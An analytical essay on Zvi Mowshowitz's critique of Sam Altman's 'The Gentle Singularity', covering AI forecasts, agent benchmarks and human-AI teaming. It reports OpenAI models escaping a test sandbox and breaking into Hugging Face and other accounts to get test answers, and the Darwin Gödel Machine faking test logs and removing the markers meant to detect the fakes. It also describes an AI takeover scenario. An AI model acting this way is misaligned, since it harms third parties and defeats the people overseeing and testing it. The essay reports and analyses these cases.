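# Zvi Mowshowitz's response to Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity"

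## What did Altman's essay say, and what kind of answer did Mowshowitz give?

*The Gentle Singularity* is a short essay that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, posted on his personal blog on 10 June 2025. He predicts that AI far more capable than any human is close, and that living through its arrival will probably feel manageable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter mostly about AI, answered with *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a passage-by-passage commentary on the essay. Mowshowitz accepts much of Altman's timeline but does not find it reassuring, as Altman does. The response seems to have appeared on 11 June, between Altman's post and Mowshowitz's regular Thursday roundup of 12 June, *AI #120*, which mentions it.

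Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period of accelerating progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want, and part of the dispute is about whose wants should count.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a function has a singularity at a point where it breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Writers on technology borrowed the term for a period in which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to predict or follow, and they have usually pictured something sudden. Riley Harris, summarising the philosophical debate, describes a machine that improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and may in this way surpass human intelligence very quickly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word with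 a 2005 book, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Fortune (2026) compares Kurzweil's account with Altman's, in which the transformation is gradual and each new capability becomes routine.

### The two writers

In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written before OpenAI existed, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a system was more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and to wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", adding in brackets that it might also be so gradual that people would barely notice. Ten years later, gradual progress became the thesis of "The Gentle Singularity".

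A page on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, reproduces both parts under the title *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. In the second part, Altman asked governments to regulate AI through a new agency, a way for officials to observe what companies could do, and safeguards such as confining advanced development to computers with no network connection. He also granted that superintelligence could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but wrote that "in my opinion it is not the default case". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told a conference audience in June 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

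Altman kept warning about AI after he had a company to run. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for independent audits before the release of new systems (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across the board). It also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) reported that in May 2023 Altman was among the technologists who put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. But he had also been writing hopeful essays. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* lists "Moore's Law for Everything" from 2021 and "The Intelligence Age" from 2024. "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, continued this optimism but no longer expressed the earlier fear.

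Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional gambler, told the podcast host Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it* that "rogue journalist about AI" was a fair description of what he now does. He publishes about five posts a week in his newsletter, "Don't Worry About the Vase", one of which is a very long AI roundup. He usually quotes a block of someone's text, comments underneath, and moves on to the next block. He explains on the newsletter's page that he condenses quotations and marks gaps with an ellipsis, but leaves most other edits unmarked and tries to keep all the relevant context. He tells readers to check the original where it matters.

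### The essay's argument

Altman opens by saying that the takeoff has started and that "we are past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole that nothing can come back across. Yet life looks ordinary, with no robots walking the streets, people still dying of disease, and most of us not spending the day talking to AI. But he thinks the least likely part of the work is done, because the scientific insights behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models will carry the field a long way.

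Altman writes that 2025 has already brought agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that can do real cognitive work. He says 2026 will likely bring systems that arrive at novel insights, and 2027 may bring robots that do tasks in the physical world. He predicts that one person will be able to get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" during the 2030s. He thinks shortages of these two have always held human progress back, so with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

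Feedback loops drive all this. AI makes scientists more productive, and some of those scientists work on AI. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In the full version, AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the same. A second loop is financial. The economic value of AI pays for data centres, which run stronger AI. A third loop, still to come, is physical. If people have to build the first million humanoid robots the old way, but those robots can then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chips, progress will move at a different speed. As data centre construction becomes automated, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity.

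Altman thinks people would mostly get used to this. Readers who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon start wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution, and he expects "the merge", his term for people and AI joining, to happen slowly. He writes that exponential progress looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". As evidence, he asks readers to compare how a prediction of near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like.

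Altman discusses the dangers near the end of the essay. He suggests first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. He then returns to the upside, writing that the industry is "building a brain for the world". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) quotes this closing passage under the label "Sounds utopian". Altman ends by wishing for a smooth and uneventful passage through superintelligence.

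### The response and its charge

Mowshowitz begins by thanking Altman for publishing the essay and says there is much good in it before he starts "tearing into various passages". He then accuses Altman of "trying to convince us that everything is going to be fine" when, in his view, the default outcome is plainly that it will not be.

The rest of the response follows the essay mostly in order, under joking headings, and mixes in other people's social media posts. Mowshowitz is not hostile throughout, and he answers "Yep" to the passage on feedback loops. But he finds no account of what humans would do once AI is better than they are at nearly everything, or of how anyone would solve alignment. He allows that some people need to hear how good a well-directed future could be, but he considers that the easy part and sums up the essay as "basically wish fulfillment". In *AI #120* he wrote more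 bluntly that Altman was selling the idea that everything would go great, and that part of the trick was to keep attention on jobs and skip the hard parts.

Mowshowitz charges that the essay sets out to reassure and that things go badly by default. He can support the first claim by quoting the essay, but his support for the second is thinner. His main reason is that people cannot adapt to something that kills them or beats them at everything. Because he is writing a commentary, he mostly takes the wider case for AI risk as known, and a reader who starts out unconvinced will probably stay that way. Oddly, he never mentions Altman's own 2015 post, which would have been his best evidence because it makes the same judgement about the default in nearly the same words.

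Mowshowitz writes that Altman's essay, like "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, spends most of its length waving away the important concerns. He was less harsh about Amodei's essay when it came out in October 2024. In *AI #86*, he called it "a mostly good essay" about what powerful AI could do, assuming people had avoided the bad outcomes and solved the problems of control and alignment.

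The earlier verdict seems the fairer one. In a passage that the discussion page *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* reproduces, Amodei says he is sketching a world in which everything goes right, and adds that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be. His optimism is explicitly conditional, whereas Altman predicts that living through the singularity will *probably* feel manageable. An author can reasonably set alignment aside when describing a world where it has been solved, but it is much harder to do so when forecasting how the singularity will feel, because that depends on whether alignment is solved. Amodei also wrote about the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, describing humanity as about to receive almost unimaginable power without it being clear that its institutions were mature enough to wield it.

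### What the response leaves out

Mowshowitz says the essay is a little too long to quote in full, and he cuts a fair amount. Most of the cuts are harmless, but three of the missing passages contain concessions by Altman that someone who read only the response would not know about.

Altman notes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT daily, so even a small misalignment across all of them can cause "a great deal of negative impact". He also expects "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away". Mowshowitz replaces that sentence with an ellipsis when he quotes the essay, although he later discusses the sentence's second half, where Altman says a richer world could consider new policies. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* gave the job losses more prominence, listing them in the bullet points at the top of the story.

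The remaining omission is the most awkward for Mowshowitz. He mocks Altman's line that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. People did those things in 1000 BCE, he points out, so the claim amounts to little more than saying that people in the 2030s will be alive. But he omits the second half of Altman's point, made in the very next sentence, that in other, still very important ways the 2030s will likely be "wildly different from any time that has come before".

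I think the main charge comfortably survives the cuts if each concession is read in context. The cuts do spoil the joke about the lakes, and they make one of Mowshowitz's later paraphrases, that Altman promises wonders "with no downsides that can't be easily fixed", look too strong. The disappearance of whole classes of jobs is a downside, and Altman does not call it easy to fix.

Altman pairs his sentence about misalignment with one about equally large benefits, then moves straight on to his forecasts. He mentions lost jobs and promises riches in the same sentence, and he uses "wildly different" to introduce a paragraph about abundance. None of these three passages addresses the outcome he feared in 2015, in which people lose control of the machines and do not survive. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Altman expects radical change. His complaint depends on it, because he keeps asking how anyone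 can predict superintelligence by 2035 and also expect human life to carry on much as before.

James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter *Faster, Please!* favours faster technological progress, also treats the essay as an attempt to persuade, though a serious one that aims to inform as well. His *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is friendly but warns that Altman is "hardly a disinterested observer". He reads the essay as a well-timed answer to public anxiety. Amodei had recently been predicting 20 percent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56 percent of experts. Pethokoukis argues that Altman makes radical change easier to accept by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental. The journalist Shirin Ghaffary, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #120*, noted that the essay appeared just as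 Meta, a commercial rival, was setting up a "superintelligence" lab and trying to hire top researchers.

Pethokoukis is sympathetic to the "gentle" thesis because he expects the change to be slow. Important technologies have historically taken a long time to get from the laboratory into the productivity figures, and he saw no sign of a short timeline in economic data, business adoption or the behaviour of markets. Altman promised that the change would be both fast and gentle, and Mowshowitz was closer to Altman on speed than Pethokoukis was.

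## Did the forecasts come true, and has the change been gentle?

Altman hedges each of his three dated forecasts more than the last. He states the arrival of agents in 2025 as fact, calls novel insights "likely" in 2026, and says only that real-world robots "may" come in 2027. Mowshowitz called this bold, allowing for the "may" and for what counts as a novel insight or a real-world task. Those allowances are large enough that, on a loose reading of "robots", the 2027 forecast had already come true when Altman wrote, since driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

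After the passage on feedback loops and robots that build robots, Mowshowitz remarks that Altman's timeline "seems to be AI 2028". This is a reference to AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors. In it, AI companies automate coding, then AI research, and go from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. In one ending, the companies keep racing and their AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down in time and a small group of people keeps control. Altman describes much the same process but calls it gentle. He never gives a date for superintelligence, so "2028" is Mowshowitz's extrapolation.

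AI 2027 was a decent forecast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. Then METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, some company will reach the point during 2027 where it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

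### Agents

METR measures AI agents by how hard a task they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human completion time. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance drops to 50 percent. The AI itself usually works several times faster than the person did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

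Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours at the end of 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve a few months later. The second number is uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements, on a set with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week. That is roughly eight times the figure of a year earlier, though METR changed the tasks in between and estimated most of the human times.

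Agents do much worse on the messy work of a real company. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to figures OpenAI published two months later, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), its agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

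Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes the most pointed use of such data. Naam estimates that AI inside OpenAI and Google can handle tasks of 16 and 9 minutes, respectively, at 80 percent reliability. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. But Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR thinks is moving at double speed, and Anthropic made METR redact the strongest evidence from that report. So the best evidence for and against a fast takeoff comes from different companies, and outsiders cannot yet combine it.

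None of this contradicts Altman's first claim. He said only that agents could do real cognitive work and that programming would never be the same, and both are true.

### Novel insights

Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to the complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that those other points all have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed, and the proof implies that the number of primes below x differs from a standard smooth estimate by at most a constant times √x · log x.

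The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against a small set of logical rules. The first version was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. To know whether the theorem is true, a reader has to trust the small checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches Riemann's. Understanding why it is true takes much more work, and the first version was too long for anyone to read for that purpose.

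This proof was one of many, though a sceptic could credit its insight to Alpöge. Mowshowitz writes that proofs have kept coming, with Google now producing them too, and calls the whole run an "extended Mathocalypse".

If anything, Altman's "likely" was too cautious. However, these results come from a field where a computer can check the answers, and AI has improved more slowly where answers can't be checked that way. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal notes that METR rated the best model "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, a year after every model had been clearly below it.

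### Robots

The robot forecast is not due until the end of 2027, but humanoid robots were already doing a little paid work by late 2025. That November, Agility Robotics announced that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia, and robots from the start-up Figure spent much of the year loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Moving one kind of object around a familiar building satisfies Altman's wording, but it is very far from the self-reproducing robot workforce in his feedback loop. Mowshowitz's "AI 2028" would require something much closer to that workforce.

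### The productivity claim

Altman also wrote that scientists were already reporting being two or three times as productive with AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not doubled or tripled too. In a competitive market, employers should bid up the pay of anyone whose work has become that much more valuable.

Mowshowitz passed the question to o3-pro, then OpenAI's strongest model. Its reply was that contracts and pay scales change slowly, employers keep part of the gain, and wages depend on what workers can bargain for rather than what they produce. The reply put the likely raise at perhaps 10 percent, arriving years late. Mowshowitz joked that his own economics had just become several times more productive. The answer is fair, because most scientists work on fixed salary scales and produce papers that nobody sells, so their pay would be a poor measure of their output even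 if Altman were right. But this only removes an objection to Altman's claim, and his evidence is still the word of an unspecified number of scientists.

The claim is also very large. If someone with a 40-hour week can do the same work in 33 hours, productivity has risen by about a fifth. Doubling it would mean saving 20 hours. Hours saved may understate the gain for people who now do things they could not have done at all. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimate for Anthropic to mean that AI is speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7, close to Altman's range. But METR made that estimate more than a year after the essay, when the tools were much better, and it covers one AI company rather than scientists in general.

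Faster work by individuals also doesn't necessarily speed up a whole field as much. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably lag behind those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. In a laboratory science, the bottleneck may be experiments, if AI makes ideas easier to produce but people still have to test them at the old speed. That is a reason to expect a gentler singularity than either writer describes, at least in sciences that need experiments. AI research also needs experiments, but many of them run entirely on computers, which is one reason to expect the acceleration there first.

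### The smooth curve

Altman's argument for gentleness relies on a real property of exponential growth. If something doubles every year, it always grows roughly a thousandfold over the next ten years, which makes the previous ten look flat by comparison. The curve never suddenly turns vertical, so people living through the growth need not feel an abrupt change.

METR's data gave him some support at the time. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Growth seems to have sped up since then. Cotra says the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months. If the change of tasks doesn't explain the difference, the curve is now steeper than the one Altman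 asked readers to look back on.

Mowshowitz does not dispute the shape of the curve. Altman is surprised at how normal life feels, and Mowshowitz replies that this is the "calm before the storm", or simply how exponentials work. He argues that the world becomes strange after something is built, rather than when people are close to building it. He also denies that people are "used to" AI. Even he, who writes about AI for a living, had not yet worked out everything he could do with OpenAI's o3. He says people pick up a few easy uses, take them for granted and ignore the rest because they are busy. He thinks this is also why AI had still led to so few scams and so little productivity growth.

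A calm present is weak evidence that superintelligence will turn out gentle, because both sides predict it. Suppose a calm 2025 had a 95 percent chance if superintelligence will turn out gentle and a 90 percent chance if it will not. Someone who thought a gentle outcome was 50 percent likely should then move to a little over 51 percent. Mowshowitz goes too far when he says that the fact that the singularity hasn't happened yet "doesn't bear on the question at all", since some pessimistic scenarios involve early trouble and each quiet year makes those less likely. But the scenarios that worry him most involve systems that do not yet exist.

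His point about ignored uses can also support Altman's case. If people are slow to use new technology, change will be slow however fast the models improve. But this depends on people being the ones who act, and AI agents increasingly act by themselves.

### "Smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully"

Altman ends the essay with "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." Mowshowitz found it hard not to hear this, and much of the essay, as "so don't regulate me". The timing gives that reading some support, since Kahn (2025) mentions in *Past the event horizon?* that Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. But Altman doesn't argue against any law in the essay. He says society must set broad bounds on how people use AI and should start discussing them soon, and by the end of 2026 he was calling for limits himself. Mowshowitz's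 reading fits the essay's mood, but it is a guess about Altman's motive.

The hope for an uneventful transition was soon disappointed. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including an unreleased research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun containing the damage before the two companies were in contact. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

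AI systems had cheated on tests before. Kahn's column of June 2025 describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that rewrote its own code to score better on programming tests. It sometimes faked its test logs. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. A year later, far more capable models also cheated on a test, and this time another company had to defend itself. Capability had risen along something like Altman's smooth curve, but the consequences jumped because the models had become able to get out of the test environment.

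A few days after the disclosure, Altman told a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, object that the word has a precise meaning. They take that meaning from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Riemer and Peter point out that today's models do not learn while they run, and that the one that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. They blame the breach on poor security at OpenAI.

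They are right about the models but probably too quick to dismiss the self-improvement loop. Vinge's idea doesn't require a model to rewrite itself. AI can speed up its own improvement by writing the code and running the experiments behind the next model, and OpenAI says its agents are doing this. The better objection is that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to train, pause or release a system. Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), adds that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

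Forecasts have been less reliable. Cotra's January forecasts for 2026 looked much too conservative by early March. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI 2027 forecasters, gave even odds that the fully automated AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November the whole group expected it in 2027. Altman uses the word "singularity" more loosely, but Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the singularity is gradual and life feels normal throughout, any new capability can count as its arrival.

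One can argue that all this supports Altman. The breach did limited damage. The victim caught it, its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI retired the prototype and accepted slower research in return for stricter controls. Altman had written that "some things will go really wrong" and that people would learn and adapt quickly. On this view, what happened in July was an example of that learning, and most people's lives carried on as before.

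OpenAI's updates make the episode look a little less contained. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had also got into four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, and a few more during other tests, though it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did adapt by slowing its own research to fix the problem, but the recovery relied on people noticing in time and on the models remaining easy to switch off. Neither is assured during the passage through superintelligence, which Altman hoped would be smooth.

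## Would people adapt to superintelligence as they adapted to industry?

Altman predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects people to be fine because something like this has happened before. A thousand years ago most people grew food. Machines now do most of that work in rich countries, and the descendants of those farmers became electricians, dentists and accountants. The amount of work was never fixed, because people who had enough to eat started wanting other things. Altman expects this to continue. He says the world wants far more software and art than it has, so if AI makes them cheaper to produce, people may want more of them.

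Altman gives two reasons besides history to expect that people would adapt. The world would be getting richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before. People also have a "long-term important and curious advantage over AI", which is that they are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care much about machines.

Altman then imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago looking at modern jobs. The farmer would call many of them fake and think that people with plenty of food were playing games to entertain themselves. Altman hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who concludes that there will be no new jobs because they can't think of any, since the farmer couldn't have thought of a dental receptionist.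 But it doesn't show that people, rather than machines, will do the new jobs.

Mowshowitz doubts that the farmer would be so dismissive. He thinks that once someone had explained modern life, the farmer would see many of our jobs as products of luxury, much like the jobs at a king's court. He hopes that people will still exist at all in a thousand years.

### Tools and agents

Mowshowitz's main objection has four steps:

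1. Earlier tools made people more capable, and people used them to do more things.
2. Superintelligence is more than a tool. Once it exists, people are no longer the smartest or most capable agents.
3. So when a new kind of job appears, an AI does that job too.
4. The exception is work that counts only if a human does it.

Mowshowitz also rejects Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that nobody adapts to decapitation or to losing the resources they need to survive or compete. In his view, Altman's assurance that people will still swim in lakes is little evidence of whether they will have work.

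Altman later told the podcaster Theo Von that people would now get to solve other problems. In *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, Mowshowitz emphatically disagrees, because the AI also gets better at solving those other problems.

An economist might answer that people would still have work because of comparative advantage, which Altman doesn't mention but could use. That wouldn't guarantee that they earn enough to live on. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of typing is an hour away from legal work. In the same way, people could have jobs that AI would do better, as long as the AI had something more valuable to do. But the lawyer needs a secretary because her own time is scarce, whereas AI systems can be copied, and Altman himself expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. If an AI can do an hour's bookkeeping for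 ten cents, an employer who cares only about the books won't pay a person more than ten cents for the same work.

### Work that needs a human

Altman's point about caring for other people is the natural reply to the exception in Mowshowitz's argument, and Mowshowitz never asks how large that exception might be. It could be very large, because if machines make most goods nearly free, people can spend more of their money on things that machines can't supply, such as contact with another person, which is part of what people want from a nurse, a priest or a nursery teacher.

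Some of this work would support only a few people. Millions of fans can watch the same few chess players or singers, so the money goes to the most famous. Care could occupy many more people, because a nurse can look after only so many patients at once. But if most people have only companionship and care to sell, and AI produces nearly everything else, the money to pay them has to come from whoever owns the AI, through spending or taxes. Caring for others might therefore give people something to do, but their income would depend on politics.

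### Chess and the merge

Altman thinks at least some people will merge with AI by deciding to "plug in" to brain-computer interfaces. Mowshowitz asks why anyone believes this, and gives chess as a counterexample. After computers began beating people, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a while. After that, in his account, the humans added nothing. People still play each other, but they have to play unplugged, because otherwise the AIs would be playing. He suspects that other jobs reserved for humans might also require them to work unplugged.

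Human-machine teams, known as centaurs, did succeed for a time. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which these teams did better than the best humans and the best machines alone. The players said they had learned where they were stronger than their program, even though it was better overall.

Shoresh then simulated such a team with two programs, one that imitates human play and a much stronger, self-taught engine. The pair could in principle gain a lot from using some of the human-style moves, but it is hard to know which ones. A network that Shoresh trained to choose them, without any chess expertise, did better than the expert. So human ideas may stay useful after humans fall behind, but a machine can both supply those ideas and choose among them.

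*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, takes a less bleak view than Mowshowitz. It argues that the human contribution need not disappear as machines improve, because people can add value in other ways. That may well describe many professions over the next few years. It applies less well to superintelligence, which would be better than people at nearly any work they could move to.

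### Do people still add anything?

Researchers say a human-AI team achieves augmentation when it does better than the person alone, and synergy when it does better than either the person or the AI alone. Mowshowitz's claim is about synergy. With augmentation only, the AI helps the worker, but the employer would get better results by using the AI alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

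In one of those studies, people classified bird photographs with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In the same study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

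Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's update, found similar results with far more data. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

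Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a doctor and an AI each make a diagnosis, and the doctor always keeps the answer when they agree. The team's accuracy then equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the doctor rightly overrules the AI, minus the share in which the doctor wrongly overrules it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds on this relation and examines seven clinical studies. In one, radiologists reading knee scans rightly overruled a simulated AI 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times, so they did worse than the AI alone. Teams did better than either the doctors or the AI alone in three of the seven studies, and in all three the doctors working alone were slightly more accurate than the AI.

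As AI improves, it becomes harder for a doctor to add to its accuracy. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time, a doctor who catches half of its mistakes raises accuracy by half a percentage point. Wrongly overruling the AI in one case out of 200 cancels that gain.

Mowshowitz's own example of a field going the way of chess is diagnosis, where he says the doctor is "arguably already a net negative" when rejecting the AI's opinion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had given him some grounds for this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They had 50 physicians work through written cases using their usual reference sources, and randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4 as well. In a 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked with a system that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the disagreements. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large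 Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and showed about half of them GPT-5's suggestions after they had answered.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% (doctor first), 85% (AI first) | 90% |
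| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials measured different things, so the rows aren't comparable. In the 2025 trial, the gap between the teams and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. But doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the three trials.

The kidney trial comes closest to testing Mowshowitz's remark. Participants corrected themselves in only 85 of the 178 cases where they had started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one. Of the 69 answers that were right to begin with, just one became wrong after a bad suggestion. In these cases, distrusting the AI led to far more wrong answers than trusting it did.

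However, real patients don't come with their cases already neatly written up. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review that found language models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians were experienced.

People also clearly help in some recent cases. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. The AI working alone, guided by a standard stock-control formula, earned a normalised profit of 0.482. People who read its advice and made the final decision earned 0.534, partly because they noticed problems the AI had missed, such as lost orders. When people could give only occasional strategic guidance, the score was 0.464. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial in which 16 expert programmers, working on code they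 knew deeply, were 19 percent slower when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Different kinds of work seem to be at different stages of the change that chess went through, so Mowshowitz is wrong if he means that people already add nothing in general. His claim that work is heading that way is better supported, because people mostly add value where they are still about as good as the AI or better, and superintelligence would remove that condition.

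None of these studies tested a brain-computer interface, and Altman could reply that a closer connection would make better teams. It might help where poor communication holds a team back. But the kidney specialists had no trouble reading GPT-5's suggestions, and they often rejected the right answer. An implant that made them accept it would improve the diagnosis by letting the AI make it.

### What evidence about jobs can show

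Workplace experiments are closer to Altman's claim, because they show what workers do after AI takes over part of their job. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Some customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled the chats it was suited to, while they handled the rest. Other workers handled every chat without the agent. With the agent, chats were shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to the chats suited to the AI. Workers with the agent also gave more attention to the chats it wasn't suited to.

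Altman could cite both results in his favor. The workers moved to the tasks that were left, and the customers may have missed dealing with a person, though they may just have disliked the AI's mistakes. But the workers had tasks to move to only because the AI couldn't handle everything, and the experiment doesn't show whether Alibaba came to need fewer workers.

We could learn more about that from national employment figures, but they would still be weak evidence about superintelligence. Steady employment today fits both views, as the calm of 2025 did. Heavy job losses would count against Altman's description of the change as "manageable", but people might still find new work later. It would be more informative to track how long people keep doing the new kinds of work. AI has created the job of supervising AI agents, for example. If AI takes over that job within a few years, workers who retrained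 for it will have to start again, and each new job may not last as long as the one before.

### The new social contract

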